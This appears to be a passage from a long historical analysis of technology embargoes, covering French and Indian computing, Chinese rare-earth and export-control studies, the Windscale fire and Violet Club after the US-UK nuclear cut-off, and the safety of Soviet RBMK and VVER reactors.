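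The plan lasted nine years and left France with some trained engineers and a majority share in the merged company, but not the independent industry it was supposed to create. If the refusal was meant to prevent a French hydrogen bomb, it failed too, because France tested one in August 1968.

### What happens to research after a restriction

None of these stories can show what would have happened without the refusal. Two recent studies come closer by comparing industries or firms that a restriction affected heavily with others it affected less.

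*Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues, 2025) studies China's restrictions on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, batteries and catalysts. In July 2010 China cut its export quota for the rest of the year by 72%, and prices rose 10- to 45-fold. The paper uses a language model to identify patents for using rare earths more efficiently or replacing them. It then measures how much each industry depended on the metals and how hard the metals were to replace.

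Outside China, an industry one standard deviation more exposed than average produced 7.4% more of these patents after 2010. Its exports also grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster than those of less exposed industries. Exposed industries in China, where rare earths were still plentiful, showed no significant increase in either. The restriction therefore redirected innovation towards the countries it targeted.

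It did much less to create new suppliers. The Mountain Pass mine in California reopened but soon closed again when its owner went bankrupt, and production resumed only in 2018. Goswami credits Japan's research on recycling and substitute materials with reducing its dependence within five years. Alfaro and colleagues' account supports the claim about substitutes more than the one about recycling, since they describe large-scale recycling as unprofitable and mining and processing as still reliant on China. The surge in patents also faded after China lifted the restrictions in 2015.

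In 2007 the United States tightened its controls on exports to China that had possible military uses. Officials had drafted a list of 77 product categories and then removed 18. The second study, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), compared Chinese firms that had imported the controlled products with firms that had imported only the removed ones.

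The affected firms' imports of controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%. Other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss, and the firms' total imports of these products fell by 55.4%. The firms' research spending rose by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%, while their sales fell slightly. Among Chinese suppliers of the controlled products, patent applications in the related technologies rose by 361%, but from a tiny base, so the increase was about 0.07 applications per firm per year.

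The results are only suggestive. When the researchers matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, patents still rose, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Officials had also removed products from the list partly because those products had less military value or were available elsewhere. The Chinese government may have been subsidising the more military technologies regardless of the controls. If so, some of the apparent effect of the controls came from those subsidies. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra patents led to lasting gains in technology or productivity.

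Chinese research was growing quickly in any case. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, traced the scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier papers. Papers produced in China accounted for 1% of those links in 2000 and 26% in 2025, overtaking American papers in 2021. Most of that rise came before the chip controls of October 2022, so any estimate of how much the controls increased Chinese self-reliance has to account for a strong existing trend.

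### Do Goswami's conditions explain the outcomes?

Goswami proposes that denial works only when the denying countries jointly control the supply chain, the target has no other partners, and the target can't easily adapt. The table applies these conditions to the modern cases.

| Case | Alternative suppliers | Unity among the deniers | Target's own capacity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian rocket engine | Russia for engines; nobody for know-how on acceptable terms | High after 1993 | Good, but new to this technology | Own engine after about 20 years |
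| Indian supercomputer | British processors; a smaller Cray | Low for components | Good in electronics and software | Own machine in three years, behind the leaders |
| French computers | American companies, for most civilian uses | Low | High | National company merged after nine years |
| Rare earths outside China | Few | One dominant supplier | High | More efficient use, little new supply |

Technical capacity explains much of whether denial builds a domestic industry. Goswami's two examples of successful denial, Iraq's nuclear programme in the 1980s and North Korean chipmaking, both involve countries with few laboratories or trained specialists. Iraq is a poor test of export controls, however, because Goswami himself says that intelligence operations and military force also helped stop its programme. Capacity was also not enough for France, which had a stronger electronics industry than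 India but achieved the least.

The other two conditions are hard to separate, because when the deniers are united, the target has few alternative suppliers almost by definition. Goswami classifies India's space programme as having faced high cooperation among the deniers while having good access to alternative partners. Both are partly true, because Russia sold India engines but not the means of making them. His framework would work better if it treated goods and know-how separately.

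Alternative suppliers can help a domestic industry by providing parts, as British chipmakers did for PARAM, but they can also take its customers. CII had to compete with IBM in its home market, as French spinners did with British yarn until the blockade. ISRO did not have this problem, since it was both the engine's developer and its main customer, and could keep paying for the work through two decades without a success. Goswami mentions demand when he discusses China, whose huge home market he considers an advantage that most earlier targets lacked. The French cases suggest that demand belongs among his main conditions.

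### The failures that nobody retells

Stories about technology denial are especially prone to survivorship bias, the mistake of judging a whole group by the members that lasted. A government that succeeds after being denied a technology has good reason to celebrate, and the denial makes its success more impressive. Governments that give up usually do so quietly, often by merging a company or letting a budget lapse. Someone who collects famous examples decades later will therefore find mostly successes and may conclude that denial generally backfires.

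Whether denial seems to have worked also depends on when it is judged. By late 2010, India had worked on its cryogenic engine for 16 years, a test flight had failed, and its stock of Russian engines was almost used up. An analyst writing then could reasonably have listed the engine as a case of successful denial. Popular accounts of domestic successes also leave out details. Those about PARAM seldom mention that India did receive a Cray, or that PARAM ran on British chips.

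The best safeguard is to choose the cases before knowing how they turned out. The econometric studies partly do this, because they count every industry or firm above a certain size, including those that did nothing. Juhász's data, for example, include the mills near the Spanish border that went bankrupt. She has also warned against applying her results too widely. In an interview for the American Economic Association's *Testing the infant-industry argument* (2018), she noted that protecting young industries had coincided with rapid growth in South Korea and Taiwan but with stagnation in Latin America.

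### Delay and design

The delays range from a few years to about two decades, depending on what counts as catching up. C-DAC took three years to build a machine faster than the one India had been refused, but Cray had improved its own machines in the meantime. ISRO needed about 20 years for its engine, perhaps ten more than it would have needed with help, although it used Russian engines to launch satellites long before that. CII never caught up with the American leaders. Research responds faster than production. Chinese firms increased their research within about two years of the 2007 controls, whereas new rare-earth mines took much longer to deliver.

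Domestic designs differed less from foreign ones than the word "indigenous" suggests. Frontline reported that the Indian engine was modelled entirely on the Russian one. CII began with an American design, and French spinners used British types of machine. PARAM differed from a Cray, but American and British companies were building parallel computers at the same time, some with the same transputers that PARAM used.

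The clearest divergence came from the rare-earth restrictions. A Korean company, for example, redesigned a position sensor to work without a rare-earth magnet. Its engineers could do this because they already knew how to make sensors and were short of only one material. Engineers who lack know-how tend to copy whatever foreign design they can get. The chip controls deprive China's AI developers of an input and its chipmakers of both machines and know-how. Judging by these cases, the developers will probably produce more original designs, while the chipmakers will rely more on imitation.

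## What happened to British nuclear safety when the United States stopped sharing?

The United States stopped sharing nuclear research with Britain in 1946 and started again in 1958. During those twelve years Britain had the worst nuclear accident in its history, and its air force received a bomb that it was afraid to store. The cut-off contributed to both. Its effect is easier to isolate than that of an embargo on a distrusted state, because Britain was a close ally that had helped start the bomb project. However, Britain had no reactors or bombs of its own before 1946, so there is no earlier safety record for comparison.

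### Twelve years without American data

In 1943 the two countries pooled their work on the atomic bomb. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, recounts that Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 to continue "full collaboration" after the war, but Roosevelt never told anyone in his government. A bill introduced by Senator Brien McMahon originally allowed some exchange of scientific information. Then in February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and the bill's "Dissemination of Information" section became "Control of Information".

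President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, usually called the McMahon Act, in August of that year. People who passed on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information, could face the death penalty. Minutes published by the US State Department record that the act allowed "no exchange of information with other nations". An American engineer who warned a British colleague about a reactor hazard would presumably have been breaking the law.

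The British government secretly started its own weapons programme in January 1947. A year later it regained limited access to American technical information through an informal arrangement, the modus vivendi of 7 January 1948. According to Brown and the US State Department, the Americans mainly wanted in return more uranium and an end to a wartime rule that they needed British consent to use the bomb. But once American officials learned that Britain intended to build bombs, they began to argue over how much to share, especially about making plutonium, the subject British reactor designers most needed to know about. The arrangement collapsed in February 1950, when Klaus Fuchs, the head of theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre, turned out to be a Soviet spy.

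Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 without American help. In October 1957 the Soviet satellite Sputnik alarmed the Americans, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan used that alarm to persuade President Eisenhower to resume cooperation. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958. It lets them exchange nuclear materials, technology and information, including weapon designs.

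### The Windscale piles

*The story of the Windscale Piles* (Hampshire, 2022) traces Britain's first plutonium reactors directly to the McMahon Act. The two "piles" at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, started up in October 1950 and June 1951. Each was a large block of graphite with horizontal channels for uranium fuel in aluminium cartridges. Fans cooled the fuel by blowing air through the channels and up a 120-metre chimney. According to Nuclear Engineering International, two tons of hot air passed through every second.

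The designers had first planned to use water, as the Americans did at their Hanford plutonium plant. They gave up the idea partly because they couldn't find a suitable site with enough pure water, and partly because they feared that a reactor that lost its water might run out of control. They chose air cooling partly for safety, but air also feeds a fire and carries the smoke outside.

During construction, the physicist Terence Price asked at a meeting what would happen if a cartridge broke open and the hot uranium caught fire, and he suggested filters for the chimneys. The others there dismissed the idea and left it out of the minutes. John Cockcroft, who led the project, ordered the filters anyway. Builders had already started on the chimneys, so the filters had to go at the top. People called them "Cockcroft's Folly" until the fire, when they trapped about 95% of the radioactive dust.

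The work was also rushed from the start. Lowry (2017) quotes the official historian, Lorna Arnold, on how staff cut a strip one-sixteenth of an inch wide from each of the cartridges' cooling fins in August and September 1950. They clipped a million fins by hand in three weeks. Aluminium absorbs neutrons, so trimming the aluminium fins helped the pile make plutonium, but the smaller fins cooled the cartridges somewhat less well.

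### Energy stored in graphite

Graphite slows the neutrons in a reactor, and the collisions knock carbon atoms out of their places in the crystal. A displaced atom holds extra energy, called Wigner energy after its discoverer, Eugene Wigner, and releases it when it drops back into a gap. DoITPoMS, a teaching resource on materials science, puts the release at 13–15 electronvolts per atom, more than three times what the same atom would give off by burning. *Using defects to store energy in materials* gives an upper figure of 2.7 megajoules per kilogram of graphite, enough to heat it by well over 1,000°C if released all at once.

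Above about 250°C, the displaced atoms can move back, so graphite that runs hot enough loses much of this energy as it forms. The Windscale graphite ran cool enough to accumulate it. The operators discovered this when Pile 2 unexpectedly heated up soon after it started running.

The operators released the energy on purpose, by a procedure called annealing. They ran the pile at low power with little cooling until part of the graphite was hot enough to start releasing energy. That energy warmed the graphite around it, and the release was supposed to spread gently through the whole core. They did this eight times in Pile 1, but over the years they found it harder to get all the energy out.

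### The fire

The operators began the ninth release on 7 October 1957. Temperatures soon fell in most of the core, which suggested that much of the graphite had kept its energy, so on 8 October they heated it again. Early on 10 October, when the core should have been cooling, one instrument showed its temperature rising, and the operators turned up the fans. Radiation then rose in the chimney. They assumed that a cartridge had burst, but it was also on fire, and the extra air made the fire worse. The remote scanner had jammed, so two men opened an inspection plug and saw red-hot fuel, which had been burning for almost 48 hours.

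Carbon dioxide had no effect on the fire, and neither did water at first. The fire died down after Tom Tuohy, the deputy works general manager, ordered the air shut off while the water kept running.

A committee under Sir William Penney, who had led the development of Britain's atomic bomb, sat at Windscale from 17 to 25 October. *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile* records that the committee interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits. It concluded that the main cause was the second heating, which the operators had applied too soon and too quickly. The committee reached this judgement quickly, when nobody could see into the core. Later inspections found that the fuel had badly overheated and damaged the nearby graphite, but that the graphite had not burned. RogerBW (2015), in *Windscale 1957, Lorna Arnold*, a review of Arnold's official history, says that the primary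 cause is still unknown.

*Thyroid cancer incidence in cohorts exposed in childhood to 131I* (2024) estimates that the accident released 1,800 terabecquerels of radioactive iodine, about a thousandth of the release at Chernobyl. The authorities destroyed milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland for about a month. In 1988 the government estimated that the fire would cause about 100 deaths from cancer over several decades, but the 2024 study found no increase in thyroid cancer among people exposed as children.

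### What could the Americans have told them?

American help would have been most useful at the design stage. RogerBW's summary of Arnold gives two main reasons for the accident, the demand for tritium (a form of hydrogen used in hydrogen bombs) and the designers' ignorance of Wigner energy. According to DoITPoMS, the designers made no provision for annealing because they did not understand the effect, and hot spots formed as a result. Engineers who knew about Wigner energy could have run the graphite hotter, or at least put their instruments where they would be needed during a release.

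The Americans did have relevant experience. Hanford's reactors were cooled by water, but Oak Ridge in Tennessee had an air-cooled graphite reactor. Some accounts say the Americans had long warned of the problem and of the risk of fire. This fits with Arnold's account if the warnings came after the British had settled the design. A general warning would also have been much less useful than detailed advice on how fast to heat the core or where it was likely to overheat, and the McMahon Act largely prevented engineers from exchanging such advice.

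By 1957, though, the British had several years of their own experience with annealing, and most of what went wrong that year did not involve American secrets. To make tritium, managers had loaded Pile 1 with cartridges containing lithium and magnesium, which burn easily. They had also trimmed the cooling fins again and packed more fuel into each cartridge, overruling technical staff's objections to both changes. The new loading shifted the hottest parts of the core, but the thermocouples that measured its temperature stayed where the original design had put them.

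In RogerBW's reading, Arnold puts less weight on these objections than on a general failure among managers and technicians to understand the risks in detail. Losing American data probably made little difference if managers knew the dangers and accepted them, but it might have mattered a great deal if nobody really understood them. The tritium cartridges fit the first explanation, since people at the site had pointed out their dangers. The second heating better fits a lack of understanding, since the operators had no reliable way of telling what was happening in the core.

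The haste was partly an indirect result of the cut-off. The government wanted tritium quickly so it could test a hydrogen bomb before a possible test ban in 1958, and it had no time to build another reactor. Britain had to develop the bomb itself because the Americans would not share theirs. But Brown's account suggests that ministers might have wanted a British bomb in any case. They hoped it would restrain the United States as well as deter the Soviet Union, and a borrowed design was unlikely to give them the independence to do that.

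### Hiding the accident from the Americans

Macmillan had Penney's report heavily censored, and the public could not read it in full until 1988. He feared it would damage public confidence in nuclear power and his talks with Eisenhower that month. The official version blamed an "error of judgment" by the staff. According to RogerBW, the government did this so that the Americans would not realise what had been happening at Windscale and would still agree to joint weapons work.

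So the prospect of ending the cut-off gave the British government a reason to hide a safety failure from the people best placed to help. Honesty would have been less risky if cooperation had already been secure. But the government also had domestic reasons for secrecy, and had covered up a leak of radioactive strontium earlier in 1957. Despite the secrecy, American and British experts held a five-day conference on graphite in London that December, more than six months before the new agreement.

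### Violet Club

British weapon designers faced an emergency in May 1957, when the first test of their hydrogen bomb design produced about 300 kilotons instead of the expected yield of about a megaton. As a stopgap, the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston quickly produced a very large fission bomb called Violet Club.

The bomb contained more than a critical mass of uranium, enough to sustain a chain reaction if it were in one solid lump. The designers prevented this by shaping the uranium into a thin, hollow sphere, surrounded by explosives that would crush it when the bomb was used. But a fire in the bomb store or a collision on the airfield might also crush the sphere and start a chain reaction.

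To keep the sphere from collapsing, Aldermaston put a rubber bag inside it and filled the bag with 20,000 steel ball bearings. It later changed to 133,000 smaller balls, which also weighed about 70 kilograms in total. A plastic bung kept them in. Before a flight, the crew hoisted the bomb into the aircraft, removed the bung and let the balls run out. The crew had to put all the balls back before returning the bomb to its store.

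The arrangement caused problems of its own:

- Once the balls were out, the bomb was live. Crews could not safely jettison it or land with it, so they could not train with it in the air or fly it to another base.
- Crews could not run the engines with the balls in, because nobody was sure what vibration would do.
- In cold weather the balls could freeze together, so Aldermaston supplied an electric blanket.
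- The rubber decayed and the steel corroded, so civilian staff had to take each bomb apart every six months, which took three weeks.

In 1960 somebody removed the bung from one of the bombs by mistake, and the balls spilled across a hangar floor, leaving the weapon armed. The air force asked for permission to store the bombs upside down so that the balls could not fall out during a fire. An Aldermaston official said the laboratory was almost certain that the balls would prevent a nuclear explosion, but could not guarantee it without a trial.

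The Americans had used the same idea as the balls in a similar fission bomb, tested in 1952, which had a removable chain of aluminium and boron inside its hollow core. They knew far more about nuclear weapons than the British did, but they had the same problem and chose much the same solution. However, they had the resources to test whether their weapons would stay safe in an accident, whereas the British deployed Violet Club's warhead without testing it at all.

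The 1958 agreement solved the problem fairly quickly. Britain received the design of an American hydrogen bomb warhead, the W28, and built its own version, Red Snow, with British materials. The Americans had already engineered and tested the design, and it was cheap to make. The air force withdrew Violet Club by 1960. Its fission warhead, in a better casing, stayed in service until Red Snow had fully replaced it in 1963. From 1962 Britain could also test its weapons at the American site in Nevada.

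The cut-off explains more here than it does at Windscale. With American designs available, Britain would not have needed a stopgap weapon. But the government could also have waited for a safer one. It already had smaller atomic bombs, and it went ahead partly because its plants were producing more enriched uranium than it needed. The laboratory also told the air force, without pressure from any foreign government, that half a megaton counted as "in the megaton range", and later reduced its estimate to 400 kilotons.

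### Bombs armed with a bicycle-lock key

American access was not enough to bring British practice into line, and the two countries protected their weapons differently after 1958. American engineers developed coded locks, which keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Britain never fitted them to the WE 177, its main air-dropped bomb.

The WE 177 bomb dates almost entirely from the period of renewed cooperation. BASIC's *A History of the UK WE 177* (2019) traces its development from 1959 to the late 1970s. By the end of the 1960s, it was one of only two British weapon designs left, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. The BBC producer Meirion Jones reported in *British nukes were protected by bike locks* that crews armed the bomb by turning a bicycle-lock key. The BBC's description, quoted in Schneier's *British Nuclear Security Kind of Slipshod*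 (2007), adds that a coin was enough to open the panel over the switch and that no second person with another key was needed. These arrangements lasted until 1998.

Jones found that officials in Whitehall had proposed coded locks and that the armed forces resisted them. The air force had direct experience of outside control. From 1958, its crews manned 60 American Thor missiles in England while American officers kept control of the warheads.

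British submarines differed too. AFP's *Britain defends nuclear safeguards after BBC report* (2007) describes a BBC finding that their commanders could in theory launch without a code from the prime minister's office, unlike those in the United States, Russia and France. The Defence Ministry defended its safeguards. One argument for the British approach is that a submarine that needs a code from London may be unable to retaliate after London has been destroyed. Schneier points out that most of the security on the bombs was procedural, so Britain relied on trained people to follow rules. The lack of coded locks shows that two close allies with the same technical information can disagree for decades about how much to trust their own officers. Because such locks protect against unauthorised use more than against accidents, their absence does not show that British bombs were more likely to go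 off by mistake.

### How much does the cut-off explain?

The cut-off probably explains much of why Windscale's designers failed to allow for Wigner energy, and some of why its operators were still improvising seven years after the first pile started. It explains less of why managers overruled their own staff in 1957 and left the thermocouples in the wrong places. Earlier American advice might well have prevented the fire, but a slower tritium programme might have done so too. The cut-off also created the need for an emergency weapon, Violet Club, and the British government decided that the need justified the risk.

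The years after 1958 can't show whether the embargo had affected British nuclear safety, because other things changed as well. Britain closed both piles after the fire and had less reason to hurry once it had a working hydrogen bomb. Its engineers had also been improving their reactors without American help. The Calder Hall reactors, already running next to the piles in 1957, were cooled with carbon dioxide, which does not feed a fire as air does.

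The renewed exchange led Britain to replace a dangerous warhead within five years, but forty years later the air force was still arming its bombs with a bicycle-lock key. Britain adopted American hardware much more readily than American rules about who could use it. An embargo that blocks safety information can leave engineers with hazards they don't understand. Lifting the embargo can help with those hazards, but it is much less likely to change what risks a government or its armed forces consider acceptable.

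## Were the Soviet and Indian reactor lines less safe because they developed apart?

The Soviet RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, was less safe than the Western reactors of its time, but isolation from the West explains only a little of the difference. Soviet engineers had found its worst flaws themselves, and the organisations in charge did not fix them. India, which developed its reactors largely alone between 1974 and 2008, has a better record. Its worst accidents resembled accidents in countries that could buy whatever nuclear technology they wanted.

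### How an RBMK could run out of control

The core of an RBMK is a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across. Vertical tubes run through it, holding uranium fuel and water that boils as it carries the heat away. As at Windscale, the graphite slows the neutrons, which helps them split more uranium. The water mostly absorbs neutrons, so when it turns to steam the chain reaction speeds up, producing more heat and more steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient (a "void" is a steam bubble). In most Western reactors the water also slows the neutrons, so losing it stops the reaction.

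According to the IAEA panel's 1992 report, each percentage point of steam in an RBMK with partly used fuel added 0.00020–0.00025 of reactivity, a measure of how far a chain reaction is from running steadily. Losing all the water would therefore add 0.020–0.025, which is four to five times β, the small fraction of neutrons that emerge seconds late (here about 0.005). This delay makes a reactor controllable. Once the added reactivity exceeds β, the reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply many times within a second.

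The designers accepted a large positive void coefficient because it let plants get more energy from each load of fuel. New RBMKs contained extra absorbers, which operators removed as the fuel aged. Measurements at the first unit, near Leningrad, showed the coefficient rising from slightly below zero with 211 absorbers in place to 5.1β with 32. The official safety calculation nevertheless predicted that the reactor would shut itself down after losing its water.

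The control rods made this worse. A length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod to keep water out of the space when the rod was up. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. The rod took 18 seconds to insert fully, and for the first few seconds the graphite replaced that water and sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core.

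The flaw did little harm as long as enough rods were already partly inserted. According to calculations made after the accident, the emergency system worked well with the equivalent of about 30 rods in the core, but with seven it accelerated the reaction for eight seconds. The rules set a minimum of 15, but the operators had to get the number from a computer 50 metres from the control desk, which took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate it. A draft design from 1965 included rods long enough to cover the whole core, with 68 reserved for emergencies. The final design had shorter rods and reserved only 21 to 24.

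An RBMK also lacked a full containment, the strong sealed building that encloses the reactor and cooling circuit at most Western plants. It had separate compartments instead. The one around the core could withstand two fuel tubes bursting, but if many burst at once, the steam would lift the 2,000-tonne lid and tear the other tubes apart. A Soviet commission under the engineer Nikolai Shteynberg noted in 1991 that foreign designers had widely adopted containments in the 1960s and 1970s. The commission did not claim that a containment would have made the Chernobyl disaster much less severe, because nobody had seriously studied the question.

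### How the explanation of Chernobyl changed

On the night of the Chernobyl accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down after a blackout. The plant should have passed this test before it went into commercial operation in 1983. The reactor's power fell far below the planned 700 megawatts of heat, and the staff got it back up to only 200, with most of the control rods withdrawn. An operator then pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons that remain uncertain, and the reactor exploded.

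In August 1986 the Soviet government admitted part of the design problem. *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, in the Los Angeles Times, reported that officials in Vienna already considered the void effect decisive. But the Soviet speakers at the Vienna meeting still blamed the operators. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that nuclear professionals elsewhere agreed, while stressing how different their own reactors were.

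Outsiders worked out what the speakers had left out. Some analysts found that the void effect alone could not easily reproduce the power surge the Soviets had published, so they looked for another mechanism. Western studies were apparently the first to publicly suggest the control rods, and Soviet experts confirmed the flaw at a conference in Vienna in 1987. Foreign scrutiny therefore exposed the defect within about a year, using incomplete data, but that scrutiny began only after the defect had helped destroy a reactor.

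By 1992 the IAEA panel had withdrawn several of its charges against the operators. It had said that the rules forbade running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no such rule existed. The staff had disconnected the emergency cooling system with the chief engineer's permission. They had also blocked a shutdown signal. The panel had believed that this signal would have saved the reactor, but now thought it might only have destroyed it sooner. The panel still blamed the staff for changing the test on the spot and for leaving too few rods in the core.

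Some of the revised account is also disputed. A Chernobyl engineer, writing in Nuclear Engineering International, rejects the panel's view that the slowing pumps helped to start the surge. He argues that the flow of water fell by only 10% over 36 seconds and that the automatic regulator coped with this. The panel declined to name a definite trigger. It was satisfied that a known defect could have caused the accident, and called the failure to remove that defect "reprehensible".

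### Was it isolation or secrecy?

The accident at Leningrad on 30 November 1975 is the best evidence that the main problem lay inside the Soviet Union. A fuel channel ruptured and released radioactive material. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect. But a commission of the ministry responsible for the reactor evidently suspected the design, because in May 1976 it called for more research on the effects of steam suddenly filling the core. One of the institutes responsible for the RBMK wanted a second, faster emergency shutdown system. Nobody installed one before 1986, and the managers of other RBMK plants did not learn the real causes of the accident.

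*Аварія на Ленінградській АЕС (1975) у контексті передумов Чорнобиля* (Юсов, 2024), a Ukrainian study of the 1975 Leningrad accident, gives a key role to Mikhail Karrask, the engineer at the controls. If that is right, the accident was even more like Chernobyl, since both combined an operator's decisions with a reactor that responded dangerously to them.

The authorities responded to Leningrad by adding the rule about a minimum number of rods. But according to a Chernobyl engineer's account in Nuclear Engineering International, the documents never mentioned that below this minimum, the emergency system could do the opposite of what it was meant to do. Staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the rule was meant to help them spread power evenly through the core. The rule resembled the "point design" information that the Bucy panel had described, except that the Soviet designers were withholding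 the reasons from their own operators.

Secrecy is only part of the explanation. When engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the rod flaw in 1983, the chief designer's organisation told every RBMK plant about it and said it would limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw, but it never did. People apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never arise. A strong regulator might have insisted on the limit, but until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design.

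Soviet designers did not need foreign help to know what a safe reactor required. Shteynberg's commission found that Chernobyl's fourth unit violated at least nine articles of the Soviet Union's own 1974 nuclear safety rules. One article required designers to prove that any reactor whose reactivity could rise with its power was safe. The authorities announced most of the main remedies within six weeks of the disaster, and engineers had proposed many of them years earlier.

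Isolation may have contributed a little, because the CoCom embargo probably slowed Soviet computing somewhat. The commission partly blamed "chronically outdated" Soviet computing for the poor safety calculations, and said that adequate three-dimensional models of the core became available only shortly before the accident. But the designers had measurements from Leningrad that contradicted their calculations, and they could have taken those seriously without better computers.

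Isolation may also have affected the choice of reactor. Soviet planners compared three domestic designs for Chernobyl and found the RBMK the worst on engineering and economic grounds. Two ministries chose a gas-cooled reactor in 1968, then switched to the RBMK in 1969 because its equipment was easier to get. A country that could order large components from abroad might not have had to make this compromise, though Soviet planners generally preferred domestic suppliers anyway.

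### Soviet reactors under Finnish rules

The Loviisa plant in Finland offers the best available comparison, because it put Soviet reactors under a Western regulator. Its two units, which started up in 1977 and 1980, are VVER-440s, so they can be compared with VVER-440s in the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. These are pressurised-water reactors and very different from the RBMK, so Loviisa can't show how an RBMK would have fared in Finland.

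Finnish negotiators found between 1967 and 1970 that their safety requirements differed from Soviet practice in several ways, according to Sjoblom and Toivola's *Operations experience in Finland*. The Finns insisted on a gas-tight containment. The reactor's six horizontal steam generators made the building unusually wide, and some components would not have survived the conditions inside an ordinary containment after an accident. The builders therefore surrounded the reactor with stores of ice, which would condense the steam from a burst pipe and keep the pressure down. According to *History*, published by the plant's owner, Fortum, the reactors, turbines and generators were Soviet, the safety and control systems were Western, and the containment and its ice condensers were licensed from the American company Westinghouse.

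The deal also shows that Soviet officials knew what foreign regulators expected. By 1970 they had agreed to supply reactors for a plant with a full containment. Five years later the Soviet government approved a design for Chernobyl's third and fourth units that had no full containment.

The Finns changed how they ran the plant as well as how they built it. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the future operators trained at the Soviet plant at Novovoronezh and were astonished at how roughly the staff there treated the equipment. The staff cooled the reactor faster than necessary, for example, and forced bolts tight when a joint leaked. The Finnish managers treated the Soviet manuals only as a starting point. Soviet plants replaced each component after a fixed period, however good its condition, whereas the Finns monitored the equipment and replaced it when it began to wear out.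 The contract had assumed up to 500 emergency shutdowns from power over the first unit's lifetime, and the unit had 13 in its first 20 years.

The Finns also found faults that mattered at other plants. Neutrons gradually make a reactor's steel vessel brittle, and metal samples kept in the first Loviisa reactor for a year had become brittle faster than predicted. Similar concerns later arose about most VVER-440 vessels, because a weld beside the core contained too much copper and phosphorus. The Finns replaced the outermost fuel with dummy elements to protect the steel, and other operators heated their vessels to restore the steel's toughness. The Finnish plant also replaced or rebuilt about 300 valves and their motors between 1987 and 1996, mainly because the suppliers had not shown that the equipment would work in an accident.

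Loviisa's owner made changes in response to foreign accidents that were slower to reach Soviet plants. After Three Mile Island, it installed instruments to measure hydrogen and radiation. It added new filters after loose insulation clogged the emergency cooling system at Barsebäck in Sweden in 1992 (Tuomisto 2016, *LTO and Maintaining the Design Integrity*).

The separate Soviet reactor line had strengths too. Soviet designers oversized many components, which made disturbances develop more slowly and put less stress on the equipment. Chromium in the Russian steel helped the pipes resist erosion. Loviisa has had two ruptures in the pipes that feed water to its steam generators. The first began in a small fitting made of Western steel, and the second followed a mistaken design change.

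According to Jänkälä, who works for Fortum, improvements at Loviisa have cut the estimated frequency of serious core damage more than tenfold. This figure is a calculation that no accident has tested, and the other VVER-440s have not had a disaster either. Finland was also richer than the Soviet bloc countries, and spent $10–20 million a year on new equipment for the two units. Still, the comparison makes it hard to blame poor safety on a reactor's Soviet origin alone. The Finnish account in Nuclear Engineering International attributes the plant's slow ageing more to the owner's traditions and culture than to the reactor type.

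Contact with Finland didn't spread these habits through the Soviet industry. Nuclear Engineering International reports that a Leningrad design institute had worked with the owner of Loviisa since 1977 on ideas for a new reactor. But the engineers who had learned most from the Finns were designing future VVERs, not operating the existing RBMKs.

### Repairs, visits and closures after Chernobyl

Engineers made the most urgent repairs to the RBMK before the Soviet Union had properly opened up. They put up to 90 extra absorbers in each core, switched to richer fuel and removed the column of water beneath the control rods. They also cut the normal rod insertion time to 12 seconds and added 24 fast rods that could stop the reaction within 2.5 seconds. Because the Chernobyl disaster prompted these changes, comparing Soviet safety before and after the opening can't isolate the effect of foreign contact.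 The IAEA panel could not easily check the changes, and in 1992 it introduced most of them with phrases such as "has been told".

In May 1989 nuclear operators from around the world met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). Its main tool is the peer review, in which a team from other plants spends a couple of weeks watching the staff work and then tells the managers what it found. WANO keeps the reports confidential, which probably makes managers more willing to admit problems, but outsiders therefore can't measure how much the reviews have improved safety.

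The reviews have become routine. The *Finnish report on nuclear safety* (2022), by the Finnish regulator STUK, lists visits to Loviisa by WANO in 2019 and 2021 and by IAEA teams in 2018 and 2020. It also mentions weaknesses the plant's owner had identified in its own safety leadership and procedures. Western governments also sent direct help. PNNL's *Leningrad (Sosnovyy Bor) Nuclear Power Plant* describes an American programme that worked at the site of the 1975 accident.

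The European Union went further and made some closures a condition of membership. Lithuania shut its two RBMKs at Ignalina at the end of 2004 and 2009. Slovakia closed two early VVER-440s at Bohunice in 2006 and 2008, and Bulgaria closed four at Kozloduy between 2002 and 2006. Slovakia and Bulgaria objected that they had already spent heavily on making these reactors safer. The EU accepted later models of the VVER-440 in Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic, so it was judging particular designs rather than rejecting all Soviet reactors.

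Russia took a different view of the same early model. By the late 1990s it was planning to run its oldest VVER-440s past their intended lifetime, and in 1996 it had replaced the whole protection system at one of them, on the Kola peninsula. Engineers on both sides could now share information freely, but their governments still disagreed about which reactors were safe enough to keep running.

### India builds alone

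India began with foreign reactors. General Electric built two at Tarapur, near Mumbai, and Canada helped build two Candu reactors in Rajasthan, which use heavy water to slow the neutrons and natural uranium as fuel. In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada ended its cooperation, and the main exporting countries agreed on common restrictions, with an exception for safety. India remained outside most nuclear trade until those countries granted it a waiver in 2008.

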